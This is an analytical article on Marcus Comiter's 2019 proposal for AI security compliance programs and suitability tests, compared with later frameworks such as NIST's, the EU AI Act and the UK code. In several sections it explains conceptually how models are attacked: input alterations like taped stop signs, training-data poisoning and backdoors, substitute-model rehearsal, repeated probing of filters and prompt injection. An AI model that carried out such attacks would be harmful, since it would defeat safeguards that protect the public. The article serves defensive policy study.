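# Marcus Comiter's AI security compliance programs and AI suitability tests

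## The 2019 report and its three-stage compliance program

In 2019, Marcus Comiter proposed AI security compliance programs, which are sets of practices that regulators would require of organizations that build or use artificial intelligence. The practices are meant to make AI systems harder for attackers to manipulate and to limit the harm when an attack succeeds. One practice is the AI suitability test, in which an organization would work out beforehand how much it should rely on AI for a given job, if at all.

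Comiter set out the program in August 2019 in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for policymakers published by the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard Kennedy School. He was then a doctoral candidate in computer science at Harvard and a non-resident fellow of the center, and his research covered machine learning, wireless networks and security. He thought that a problem known only to "a tiny subfield of yet another subfield of computer science" would soon matter to armies, police forces, social networks and carmakers.

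Comiter uses the term "AI attack" for the deliberate manipulation of an AI system to make it malfunction. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the report "pretty decent" but objected to the term in Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019). Wilson pointed out that security researchers call the subject adversarial learning, so anyone who searches for "AI attack" will miss the academic literature. The complaint is fair, since the officials Comiter wanted to reach are the people least likely to know the other term.

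### Input attacks and poisoning attacks

Both kinds of attack exploit the way machine learning works. A learning program goes through a large set of examples, such as labeled photographs, and finds the patterns of color and shape that go with each label. The resulting model applies those patterns to new pictures.

An input attack changes what goes into a model without changing the model itself. In Comiter's example, someone puts a few pieces of tape on a stop sign. A human driver still sees a stop sign, but the car's model outputs "green light". The model learned from photographs of stop signs in sun and shade and from many angles, but never with tape in that spot. The tape only has to disrupt the few patterns on which the model's answer depends, and need not make the whole sign look like a light. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks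 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the well-known error as a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign, which is about as dangerous.

How much work this takes depends on what the attacker already has. Someone with a copy of the model can use standard optimization methods to find a suitable alteration automatically, and free software for this existed by 2019. Someone with only the training data can build a substitute model and design the attack on that, because attacks that work on the substitute tend to work on the original too. Without the data, an attacker can collect similar data, or send inputs to a public service and study its outputs. An attacker with none of these can still upload variants until one gets through. Much of Comiter's program consists of pushing attackers from the easier methods toward the harder ones, but he does not claim that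 it stops this kind of trial and error.

A poisoning attack happens earlier, while the model is still learning. Suppose a security camera system must admit Alice and refuse Bob. An attacker who gets into the training data replaces some of the pictures of Alice with pictures of Bob and keeps the label "Alice". The finished system then lets Bob in, and nobody has to touch the camera. An attacker can also use poisoned data to plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness to exploit later. Alternatively, the attacker can break into the computer that stores a properly trained model and replace the model file with a compromised one.

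### Why Comiter ruled out a patch

Comiter argued that AI attacks, unlike most attacks on ordinary software, do not depend on a mistake in the code that a programmer can correct. A training dataset is finite and an attacker can invent endless alterations, so a model will always meet inputs unlike any it was trained on. A model also learns only from its data, so anyone who corrupts the data corrupts the model. Because nobody could say exactly what a neural network had learned, it was hard to repair one or even to tell an attack from ordinary poor performance. He acknowledged that researchers might eventually find technical remedies and wanted governments to fund that research. Until then, policy would have to make attacks harder and limit the damage from those that succeeded.

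Later work has supported the premise. Vassilev and colleagues report theoretical results implying that fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model processes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, judged that this attack may never be totally mitigated and advised developers to reduce its likelihood and impact.

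Comiter's conclusion has held up better than his explanation. He described AI systems as pattern matchers with "no knowledge, no thought, and no intelligence", which was a defensible account of the image classifiers of 2019 but does not fit the systems of 2026 well. Language models now write software, browse the web and run programs for users, yet attackers can still manipulate them, so the weakness does not appear to go away as models improve. It may matter more in capable systems because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, an attacker who hijacks a model with access to tools can make it run code or leak data.

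### Planning: the data before the model

Comiter grouped his requirements into three stages: planning, implementation (building and running the system) and mitigation (responding to attacks). He intended the program as a template for each industry and its regulator to adapt.

Planning begins with the suitability test. An organization that decides to go ahead must then examine its data, and Comiter gives five questions to ask of every dataset:

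- Could an adversary have shaped the data at its source? An air force that records the radar signatures of enemy aircraft is recording objects that the enemy owns and can alter.
- Does an adversary know about the collection? One who knows has a reason to interfere with it.
- How did people prepare the data? Sorting and labeling give someone a chance to steal or tamper with it.
- What errors does the dataset contain? People mislabel things and sensors fail.
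- What does it lack, or hold too little of? A model will do badly in situations that its examples leave out.

Depending on the answers, the organization checks and discards suspect items, prepares the data again if somebody may have compromised that step, or collects more data. The last two questions concern ordinary data quality as much as attacks, so the exercise would be useful even to an organization that is never attacked.

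The five questions suit a hospital or police department with its own records much better than the developer of a large modern model, who may be unable to answer them. Comiter already worried that datasets with millions of items, many from public sources, would hide poisoned ones. The difficulty has grown since. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in most cases no single entity controls all the data behind a large general-purpose model, and that the dataset is often a list of links to files on other people's servers. A developer in that position cannot say who might have altered the data at its source.

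The other planning requirement is to restrict data sharing. Comiter wanted organizations not to share data for critical applications by default, and to have written rules and require good reasons for exceptions. He suggested encrypting data separately for each user and application, to keep copies from spreading and to let an organization trace a leak to whoever caused it. He knew this went against established practice, since the federal government's own AI research plan called for agencies to share data openly and much of the field's progress rested on public datasets. He objected to openness as the default only where an attack could do serious harm.

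### Implementation: guarding the parts and watching for rehearsals

In 2019, organizations often left datasets and models on poorly protected machines because few people thought they were worth stealing. Comiter calls datasets and models "soft" assets and recommends that organizations protect them like passwords, by encrypting them in storage and in transit, controlling who holds the keys, and not disclosing which tools and settings went into the model. These are conventional computer security measures applied to more files, and they are probably the least controversial part of the program.

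Protecting a model is harder when it runs outside its operator's facilities. A self-driving car has to carry its model on board because waiting for a response from a distant data center would take too long. An attacker can therefore buy a car, study its model, and use what they learn to attack every other car of the same type. Comiter proposes encryption and hardware that resists tampering by its owner, but he doesn't estimate how long either would withstand an attack.

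Since protection will sometimes fail, operators must also watch for attacks in preparation. They have the familiar task of noticing when someone opens the files without permission, but they must also detect attackers who never break in and only use the service as any customer might. Comiter imagines a user who sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times. The user could be a developer testing new software or an attacker trying out alterations until one gets past the filter, and the operator has only the user's behavior to judge by.

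Watching behavior lets a defender notice a hundred suspicious attempts without having to recognize each manipulated input when it arrives, an advantage that Comiter did not spell out. Recognizing such inputs is very hard, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that it is equivalent to building a robust classifier, which nobody has managed to do. For language models, David C similarly advises watching for a run of failed requests to a connected tool, since attackers will probably have to refine their attack and the failures may expose them early. Watching behavior does nothing against an attacker who develops the attack privately on a substitute model and submits a single finished input.

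### Mitigation: response plans and a map of shared parts

Comiter assumed that some attacks would succeed, so he argued that each operator should identify the most likely attacks and plan its responses in advance. If someone puts tape on a stop sign, for example, the plan is to send a police officer immediately, because a driverless car will run the sign before its passengers can intervene. Officers would need training to recognize that apparent graffiti may be an attack, and police forces would need agreements with the companies that control the cars.

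For social networks, Comiter drew on Facebook's handling of the video of the 2019 mosque shooting in New Zealand. Facebook's algorithms automatically removed 1.2 million of the 1.5 million known uploads as they came in, and the company had to find the other 300,000 by additional methods. Automation caught 80% of the copies Facebook knew about, and a smaller share of the total if others escaped notice. Comiter does not say that attacks on the filter explain the misses, so the case is weak evidence about AI attacks, but it is decent evidence that a platform needs a second method, involving people, ready in case the filter fails for any reason.

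The last requirement is what Comiter calls rapid shared vulnerability mapping. Organizations reuse datasets and models because they are expensive to make, and one theft or corruption can then endanger several systems at once. The map records who uses what, so that nobody has to reconstruct it during an emergency. Take an invented delivery company with four AI systems:

| System | Street-photo dataset | Purchased vision model | Outside labeling firm |
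|---|---|---|---|
| Sign detector in vans | uses | uses | uses |
| Road-damage survey | uses | – | uses |
| Parcel sorter | – | uses | – |
| Invoice reader | – | – | uses |

If a thief copies the street photographs, the company can see from the first column that the sign detector and the road survey are now easier to target with input attacks. If the vendor admits that someone tampered with the vision model, the sign detector and the parcel sorter need a replacement model. If the labeling firm is dishonest, three of the four systems may be compromised, including the invoice reader, even though it is unrelated to roads.

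The map needs to record dates as well as shared parts, because stealing a dataset exposes every system built from it, whereas corrupting it harms only the systems trained on it afterwards. The map also needs to trace dependencies back more than one step. In this simplified example, if the vendor trained its vision model on the same street photographs, the parcel sorter depends on them too, although its row does not list them.

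### Who would have to comply, and who would make them

Comiter would make compliance mandatory for government users of AI and for companies that sell AI to the government. A government office could apply for a waiver if a successful attack on its system would have no effect. In the private sector, compliance would be mandatory only for high-risk uses, meaning those where an attack would have severe consequences for society or public safety. It would be optional for everyone else, because he did not want to burden a young and fast-changing industry.

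Much therefore depends on what counts as "high-risk", and Comiter gives two examples instead of a threshold. Self-driving cars clearly qualify. His other example is content filters, even though he says elsewhere that a platform with a defeated filter is no worse off than one with no filter. He expected companies to argue that they fell outside the category, and his text would give a regulator little basis for answering them.

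He proposed working through Congress and existing agencies rather than creating a new one. Congress could write the requirement into any law on social networks. The Justice Department could work through its ties to police forces and make compliance a condition of its grants. The Department of Transportation or its road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, would oversee self-driving cars, and regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would oversee other consumer products. A Pentagon office would run the military's version.

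These bodies would hold organizations to a standard of "reasonable efforts". Because nobody can rule out every attack, they would judge an organization on whether it ran a rigorous suitability test, protected its data and models, improved its detection and had a response plan. The standard is realistic, but a company could meet it through diligence and still have a system that any competent attacker can fool. Comiter leaves the penalties for falling short to each regulator.

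The law behind "reasonable" was also less developed than he implied. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a July 2022 workshop of security researchers, lawyers and officials, found that the FTC had brought scores of cases against companies that failed to secure consumers' data, but that its authority to demand reasonable security remained uncertain and that no case had directly applied the idea to a vulnerable AI system. Courts had decided so few cybersecurity cases on the merits that clear standards had hardly emerged, even for ordinary software.

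Musser and colleagues disagree with Comiter on a larger point. They accept that fixing a flaw in a model may require expensive retraining or may not be feasible at all, but they conclude that the differences from ordinary software do not justify a separate set of processes. They would extend existing cybersecurity law before regulating AI security as a topic of its own. In practice the two positions are fairly close, because Comiter also relies on existing agencies and about half of his program is conventional security. The workshop's approach could lose the other half, especially the questions about data and the suitability test, which a security team would not ask by habit. The workshop's caution about sweeping new law seems right for 2022, when most known attacks had taken place in research settings.

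### The payment-card precedent

Comiter modeled his program on PCI compliance, the payment-card industry's security regime. PCI is an odd model for a proposal about regulators because it works mainly by private contract. The card companies back the standard, and a shop that wants to take cards agrees with its bank to meet it. A shop that fails to meet it risks financial penalties or the loss of card payments, which few shops can afford.

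Comiter's plan doesn't give the FTC or the transport agencies that kind of power over a company. The nearest equivalents are government purchases of AI systems and Justice Department grants to police, where an organization that ignores the rules loses money without anyone having to prove a violation in court. The comparison with PCI gives little reason to expect a private carmaker or social network to comply.

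Comiter does not show that PCI reduces breaches, and his only reference for it is the website of the industry's standards council. A simple comparison of breach rates would not settle the question, since businesses that pass a security assessment probably have more money and better staff than those that fail. PCI also protects secret information, and keeping card numbers secret defeats most of the purpose of an attack on a shop. A carmaker can keep its model and data entirely secret, but an attacker can still try pieces of tape on a stop sign until the model misreads it. PCI is a fair precedent for getting a large and varied industry to adopt a common list of precautions, but Comiter has no data on whether his list would reduce successful attacks.

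### Secrecy against outside checks

Comiter treats the program's effect on fairness as its most serious drawback. Outsiders often need an AI system's data, methods or model to check whether it treats people equally, but under his program, organizations should avoid publishing these. His example is software that helps courts decide on bail, where the public has a strong claim to both security and fairness. He suggests that a trusted third party could carry out the fairness audit in confidence.

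The remedy addresses part of the problem, since an auditor with full access can compare error rates between groups of defendants and publish the figures without releasing the records. But Comiter gives the idea only half a sentence, and does not say who would choose or pay the auditor, whether the findings would be public, or how a defendant could challenge them. The auditor would also hold a copy of sensitive material, so there would be another place to steal it from, which would have to be added to the shared-asset map.

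It is also unclear how much secrecy a bail system needs. Comiter does not describe what an attack on one would look like, and by his own account attackers can succeed without access to the model or the data. Secrecy makes attacks harder, to a degree that varies by case, but it certainly deprives outside researchers of access. That seems a poor reason for a court system to keep its model and data secret by default.

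An auditor cannot remove the conflict, because some of it lies in the models. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimized to withstand attack may be less accurate and less fair, so somebody has to choose how much accuracy and fairness to give up for security. Many participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe wanted developers to disclose such choices when a system affects decisions about things like housing, credit or employment. Participants also widely supported telling people when a high-risk system is being used to evaluate them, but many insisted that disclosure should not extend to every vulnerability. A court could follow that advice alongside a confidential audit. A defendant might learn quite a lot from a statement that the designers had accepted more errors in exchange for security, while an attacker would learn little.

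## The suitability test for deciding whether to use AI

An organization would run the suitability test before it collects data or builds anything. The Belfer Center report sets five questions:

- Value: what economic and social benefit would the AI system bring? Comiter admits that the answer will be subjective.
- Ease of attack: how hard would an adversary have to work? Public training data makes an attack easier, and so does data that outsiders could collect again for themselves.
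- Damage: how likely is an attack, and what would it do?
- Opportunity cost: what would people lose if the organization went without the system?
- Alternatives: could a method without AI do a similar job at a similar cost?

The test produces a recommended level of AI use, ranging from a fully autonomous system, through closer or looser human supervision, to no AI at all. Comiter liked the middle of this range. He praised the US military for building AI that assists human operators without replacing them, because an attack on such a system would not have its full effect. He cited the American nuclear command system as a precedent for refusing a technology outright, which he said still ran on 1970s computers because newer ones had weaknesses too dangerous for that job.

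The question about alternatives may be the most useful of the five, because it can sometimes be answered without estimating the odds of an attack. A Chinese government tax office used facial recognition to validate invoices, and criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes (fake video made with AI) to defraud it of $77 million. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), judged the system needlessly vulnerable, since the office could have registered people in person and issued them cryptographic keys.

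### Advice, leniency and late testing

Regulators would mostly help organizations carry out the test. They would write specific tests and metrics for closely regulated sectors and general guidelines for the rest, and they would advise organizations on their answers and the final decision. They would also announce that they will consider an organization's effort on the test when assigning blame for an attack. A company that tested in good faith might then face milder consequences than one that ignored the test.

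Leniency gives companies a reason to run the test, perhaps even where it is optional. But it rewards effort, so a company that documented its test thoroughly could deploy an unsuitable system and still hope for leniency. An agency that had helped a company decide would also be judging its own advice after an attack. Comiter doesn't address this conflict of interest. The obvious remedy would be to separate the advisers from the enforcement staff.

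He also wanted organizations and regulators to test systems already in use. If a system proved too vulnerable for its current level of AI use, the operator would have to update it promptly, and in some cases take it offline until then. The operator would presumably add human oversight or guard the data better, since Comiter held that nobody could patch the weakness in the model itself. Testing a system already in use also changes the answers, because a bank that has replaced its fraud investigators with software, for example, no longer has them as an alternative. Comiter set no schedule for repeating the test, although he expected one-click attack tools to spread.

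### Enemy aircraft and extremist posts

Suppose an air force wants a system that identifies enemy aircraft by their radar signatures. It collects the signatures itself, encrypts them perfectly and detects every intrusion into its networks. The enemy can still record the signatures of its own aircraft, train a substitute model on them and use that model to develop an attack, all without stealing anything. Comiter concludes that AI may not suit this job.

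He has answered only one of his five questions. He does not say how much harm a misidentified aircraft would do, or whether human operators could do the work fast enough, and without those answers the test cannot rule the system out. "Easy" also needs qualifying, because the enemy would have similar data but not the model. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. The enemy would then have to reproduce the alteration on a real aircraft. Still, a state has the resources to keep trying, and Raff and colleagues consider governments a special case because their adversaries are other states.

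Comiter's other case, a social network's use of AI filters for extremist content, passes the test. Internet users were sharing more than three billion images a day, too many for human staff to check, so he sees no real alternative to AI. He reasons that the most damage an attack could do is make the filters useless, "an outcome no worse than not deploying them in the first place".

That claim conflicts with the rest of his report. He warns that attacks on filters will probably go unnoticed, because the altered post gets through, and that filters are in many respects the only defense platforms have. A platform that trusts a defeated filter has less reason to hire moderators, restrict uploads or rely on user reports than one that knows it has no filter. Comiter also describes attacks that cause false alarms, such as making a security camera treat stray cats as intruders until somebody switches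 it off. The same kind of attack could make a content filter remove harmless posts, which would not happen on a platform without one.

Using a filter is probably still right. An attack may get some items through while the filter goes on catching others, and the volume of three billion images a day is a strong argument for having one. The mistake matters more for how much the platform spends on backup measures. If a defeated filter does no harm, there is little reason to pay for the periodic manual audits and extra human review that Comiter recommends in this case.

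### Turning five answers into a decision

Comiter tells organizations to weigh the answers but gives no weights, scale or threshold. He says only that the consequences of an attack and the availability of other options deserve particular attention. He points to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) cost analysis as inspiration. As Soodoo explains in *A Primer on the NHTSA Rulemaking Process* (2017), the agency starts by measuring a safety problem from police reports of crashes. It then develops tests with pass/fail criteria and checks that the benefits of a new rule outweigh its costs. An organization using the suitability test would weigh benefits and costs in a similar way, but without crash records or a pass mark.

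The questions also overlap. A system's value is largely what an organization would lose by going without it, so scoring the two separately can count the same benefit twice. Comiter includes the likelihood of an attack under damage, but likelihood depends partly on ease of attack, so an easily attacked system could be marked down twice for the same weakness.

In a hypothetical example that is not Comiter's, the net value of each option is its benefit minus the product of the chance of a successful attack and the damage it would do, in arbitrary units. The non-AI method has a fixed net value of 30.

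| Option | Benefit | Damage from an attack | Net value at a 10% chance | Net value at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 100 | 2,000 | -100 | -300 |
| Human review | 70 | 300 | 40 | 10 |
| Non-AI method | 30 | – | 30 | 30 |

Human review is best if the chance of attack is 10%, and the non-AI method is best if it is 20%. The switch comes at about 13%, where 70 minus 300 times the chance equals 30. Full autonomy is best only if the chance is below about 1.8%.

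Suppose the organization counts every benefit twice, once as value and once as opportunity cost. At a 20% chance of attack, human review scores 80 and the non-AI method 60, so the organization picks the wrong option. It could avoid this by dropping the opportunity-cost question, or by defining opportunity cost as the benefit beyond that of the best alternative.

### How likely is an attack?

The choice between human review and the non-AI method depends on whether the chance of attack is nearer 10% or 20%, and either figure would be hard to defend for a system that nobody has built yet. Attacks can also be easy but unlikely. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to change a patient's diagnosis would find it simpler to alter the medical record than to manipulate the scan to fool a model. Of the eight supposedly real-world cases they examined, six were academic demonstrations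 or flaws that outsiders had reported to the company. That is decent evidence that ease of attack overstates the risk for an ordinary business. It is weaker evidence for language models with access to tools, because none of the eight cases involved them and they offer an attacker more to gain.

For a system already in use, Raff and colleagues recommend thoroughly checking a random sample of its outputs to set an upper limit on the plausible rate of attack. If reviewers check 3,000 random decisions and find no manipulation, the true rate is probably below about 0.1%. This would suit a content filter, and it makes retroactive testing better informed than the original test. It would help little with the aircraft classifier, because Comiter expected a military enemy to save its attack for the moment that mattered most, and years without an incident would be very weak evidence that no attack was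 coming.

The deeper difficulty is that attackers choose which attack to carry out. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker with two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. A defender who expects B spends the whole budget on defending against it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it won't and turn to A. On the paper's figures, defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, whereas splitting the budget saves 576,000. The example is about terrorism, but it fits AI well because an attacker who rehearses on a substitute model is also finding out privately whether an attack will work.

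Brown and Cox advise the defender to work with a range of probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case. In the illustration, if the chance of attack could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, human review might be worth as little as 10, so the cautious choice is the non-AI method, which is worth 30. This rule is very conservative, since human review does better over about half of that range. The illustration also favors the non-AI method by assigning it no risks.

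It also simplifies by assuming the same chance of attack for every option. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that formulas of this kind ignore correlations between the terms. A fully autonomous system that can do 2,000 units of damage is a more attractive target than a supervised one that can do 300, so the two probably don't have the same chance of attack.

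*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more elaborate way to quantify AI risks, which is to collect experts' estimates, fit probability distributions to them and run simulations that produce a range of possible risks instead of a single figure. A suitability test could use this method, but the experts' estimates would still need to be checked against data. Analysts of ordinary cyberattacks have historical rates, although most of the statistics behind *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) are somewhat dated. There is so little data on biological attacks that, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the estimates can't be validated. An organization planning a new kind of AI system will often be closer to the biological case. It would probably do better to calculate the chance of attack at which its decision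 changes, 13% in the illustration, and judge whether the real chance is more plausibly above or below that figure.

### Whether human review limits the damage

The illustration assumes that human review cuts the damage from 2,000 to 300. If review left the damage above 400, the non-AI method would be the better choice even at a 10% chance of attack.

Comiter concedes that supervision may not protect against every attack. People are good at catching inputs that fool only the machine, such as a subtly altered propaganda image. But moderators who see only what the filter flags will never see an image that has fooled it. The manual audits Comiter recommends for filters avoid this problem if they include posts the filter let through.

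Human reviewers can also run out of time when many systems fail at once. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on after encountering traffic signals that had lost power. According to Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, the sudden failures appear to have overwhelmed the company's remote human operators. Nobody had attacked the cars, but an attack on a model shared by a whole fleet could deliberately cause a similar surge. An organization that relies on human review would need enough staff to handle such a surge, and would have to subtract the cost of that staff from the benefit of using AI.

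### Who runs the test

Comiter leaves the test to the organization that wants the system, even though he calls commercial firms "woefully incapable or unwilling to address cybersecurity concerns". A firm that applies the test honestly can still get the wrong answer if it counts only its own losses. Suppose the company in the illustration would bear a tenth of the damage and the public the rest. At a 10% chance of attack, full autonomy is then worth 80 to the company, human review 67 and the non-AI method 30. The company will choose full autonomy, which is the worst of the three options when the public's losses are included.

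The report says an organization should be able to justify the value it claims for AI if an auditor or outside reviewer asks. The organization may want to consult law enforcement, academics and think tanks on the test's individual questions and on the final decision. It may also want to run red-teaming exercises, in which its own side stages attacks. In industries that have neglected security, Comiter thought a regulator such as the FTC might have to force the discussion.

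Red-teaming is the best of these because it produces direct evidence of how easy an attack is and what it would do. But it is little help in judging who would attack or whether the system is worth having. The consultation is voluntary, so a company that expects unwelcome advice can skip it. Comiter does not say who would carry out the audit or when, and an audit done after an attack would not protect the people already harmed.

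NHTSA has to publish its proposals and take comments, and Soodoo reports that comments with empirical evidence get the most attention. Comiter's test has no public stage. A company could publish the benefits it expects, the alternatives it rejected and who would bear the damage, but show its findings on ease of attack only to the regulator, since attackers could read anything it published.

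## How civilian risk-management frameworks since 2023 compare

Since 2023, governments have issued several sets of rules and advice that overlap with Comiter's program. Few of them bind private companies, and few address whether a job needs AI at all.

| Instrument | Who must comply | Risks covered | Asks whether to use AI? | After an attack | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comiter's proposal (2019) | Government users and suppliers, high-risk private uses | Attacks on AI | Yes, including non-AI methods | Response plans | Sector regulators |
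| NIST framework (2023) | Nobody | AI risks of all kinds | Yes, including non-AI methods | Response and recovery plans | The organization |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | Providers of high-risk systems | Errors, faults and attacks | No | Response measures | Mostly the provider, with regulators behind it |
| UK code (2025) | Nobody | Security of AI | In part | Incident and recovery plans | The organization |
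| US agency memorandum (2025) | Federal agencies | Harm to rights and safety | In part | Fix the system or stop using it | The agency |
| White House Accord (2026) | Nobody, though six companies signed | Dangerous capabilities and behavior | No | Fix identified problems | Internal team, outside auditor, board |

### NIST's framework and the decision to deploy

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for any organization that builds, buys or uses AI. The *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and training. "Map" covers working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" covers testing the system and tracking the risks, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them. The framework is voluntary, and users can pick the parts that suit them. NIST is revising it.

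The mapping work should give an organization enough information for "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy a system. Under Manage 1.1, the organization decides again whether development or deployment should proceed, and also whether the system achieves its purpose. NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion playbook, explains that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem and describes formally weighing risks against benefits as standard practice. Under Manage 2.1, organizations should take account of "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods", and the playbook suggests a process for considering manual and semi-automated methods.

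These items in NIST's framework are the closest counterparts to Comiter's suitability test, although the similarity is not evidence that NIST drew on his report. Other items cover expected benefits, the costs of errors, and the likelihood and size of each impact. No item specifically covers ease of attack, which would come under a general evaluation of security and resilience. An organization could therefore go through the whole framework without asking whether an outsider could collect the same data and build a substitute model, which is Comiter's most distinctive question.

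NIST's second decision improves on a test done only before anything is built. An organization that has built a prototype and tried to attack it knows much more about the system's weaknesses than one guessing from a plan. But by then it has also spent money and will be more reluctant to stop, so the early decision is still worth making.

Neither Comiter nor NIST specifies how much risk is acceptable, and NIST's framework lets each organization set its own tolerance. If the Chinese tax office that lost $77 million to fake faces had followed the framework's Manage 2.1, which calls for considering non-AI alternatives, it might have chosen in-person registration. But it could also have recorded that alternative and used facial recognition anyway.

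In its 2022 comments on the framework's second draft, the ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, asked for more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy AI at all, including on non-AI alternatives. The criticism still seems fair, because Manage 2.1 mentions alternatives in half a sentence and the playbook has no method for comparing them with the AI system.

The organization also decides whether and how to check its systems. NIST recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not work directly on developing the system, but no regulator enforces this, so a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can choose its own reviewers or ignore the framework.

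### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts legal duties on private companies. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The duty falls on providers, mainly the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own names. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components or inputs designed to cause mistakes.

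That is close to the second and third stages of Comiter's program. Violations can bring fines under the Act of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. They assess their own compliance for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, but national regulators can investigate.

The Act also defines "high-risk" in far more detail than Comiter did, which gives regulators a firmer basis for deciding who must comply. But Article 15 would not cover most of his examples, including some of the systems that worried him most. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include content filters, driverless cars mostly come under separate EU vehicle rules, and military systems are exempt. Bail software, another of his examples, would probably count as high-risk because the list includes some uses of AI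 in courts and policing.

The EU AI Act bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. For high-risk systems, a provider must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level but does not have to show that AI is a better choice than another method. A system could fully comply with Article 15 and still fail Comiter's suitability test because a safer alternative exists.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers need to check the Act's latest amendments for the date that applies to their systems.

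### The UK code and the rules for US agencies

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code is voluntary and has 13 principles, and its content is probably the closest of these instruments to Comiter's program. Under the code, organizations should keep an inventory of their data, models and other assets and how they depend on one another, which is much of what Comiter wanted from his map of shared parts. They should also monitor how their systems behave, and maintain and test plans for incidents and recovery. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Buyers can write a standard into contracts, which gives suppliers a reason to comply even without a law.

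Under the code, an organization deciding whether to create an AI system should document the problem it wants to solve and the security risks. This is the start of a suitability test, but the organization has to decide for itself how to weigh the risks against the need for the system.

US federal agencies have a firmer obligation under Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, expected benefit and risks. An official must accept the remaining risk. Unless the agency has a waiver, it must stop using a system that does not meet the minimum practices.

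This amounts to a decision on whether to deploy, with a consequence for getting it wrong. But the memorandum covers harm from AI in general, so an agency could complete the assessment without thinking much about attackers. Comiter would grant a system a waiver if a successful attack on it would do no harm. The memorandum instead lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, and those may be the operations where an attack would do the most damage.

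### What the count of 136 concerns can support

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that NIST's AI risk-management framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, but this figure is misleading.

Five researchers read NIST's framework, a British data-protection toolkit and an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI line by line. They recorded a concern wherever following a recommendation as written could compromise security. They found 136 concerns: 78 in NIST's framework, 30 in the British toolkit and 28 in the EU list. They rated each concern's probability on a five-point scale and its severity on a four-point scale, then used both ratings to assign it one of four risk levels. Four industry experts reviewed a subset weighted toward the most serious concerns, and a concern counted as valid only if at least three of them agreed.

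Under the paper's formula, the 69.23% is the share of the concerns the researchers found in NIST's framework that they rated high or extremely high. It doesn't measure the share of AI risks that the framework leaves open, because the researchers did not count the risks it handles well. If NIST fixed only the concerns rated below high, the figure would rise to 100%.

The paper's arithmetic is also unreliable. A score of 69.23% corresponds to 54 of the 78 concerns, but the breakdown by risk level puts only 49, or 62.8%, in the top two levels. The discussion section gives 56.41%, which would be 44 concerns. One table swaps the NIST and EU counts.

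Another of the paper's metrics is uninformative. The researchers calculated the share of each framework's total risk that came from each root cause, such as vague wording, and then averaged those shares. They report 0.25 for NIST and 0.33 for the EU list and treat the higher number as worse. But the shares always add up to one, so the average is just one divided by the number of root causes, which was four for NIST's text and three for the EU list.

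The individual findings are more useful than the scores. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern in NIST's text, with a reliability score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. They note, for example, that NIST doesn't define "acceptable limits" or specify how often "regular tracking" should happen. A company that treats the framework as a security standard would have to fill in those details itself. Comiter's program would attract the same criticism, since its terms "reasonable efforts" and "high-risk" are at least as vague.

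### RAND's four models

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, take up the question of who should enforce AI security. Their report for RAND, an American research organization, concerns the developers of the most advanced models and how to get them to protect those models from theft, misuse and tampering. It sets out four approaches:

- Congress requires developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. An institute in the Commerce Department inspects them and can fine them or suspend their operations.
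- Federal agencies use only models from developers that have met security requirements and passed an outside assessment. A developer that falls short can lose its authorization.
- An industry consortium sets standards and certifies the companies that choose to join. It can withdraw a certificate and publicize the failure.
- Companies regulate themselves, and the government helps with technical standards, intelligence about threats and security testing.

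Mitch and colleagues expect the first approach to provide the most security and place the heaviest burden on industry, and the last to do the least of both. These ratings are judgments, as they had too little public data on security performance to say which existing regimes protect best.

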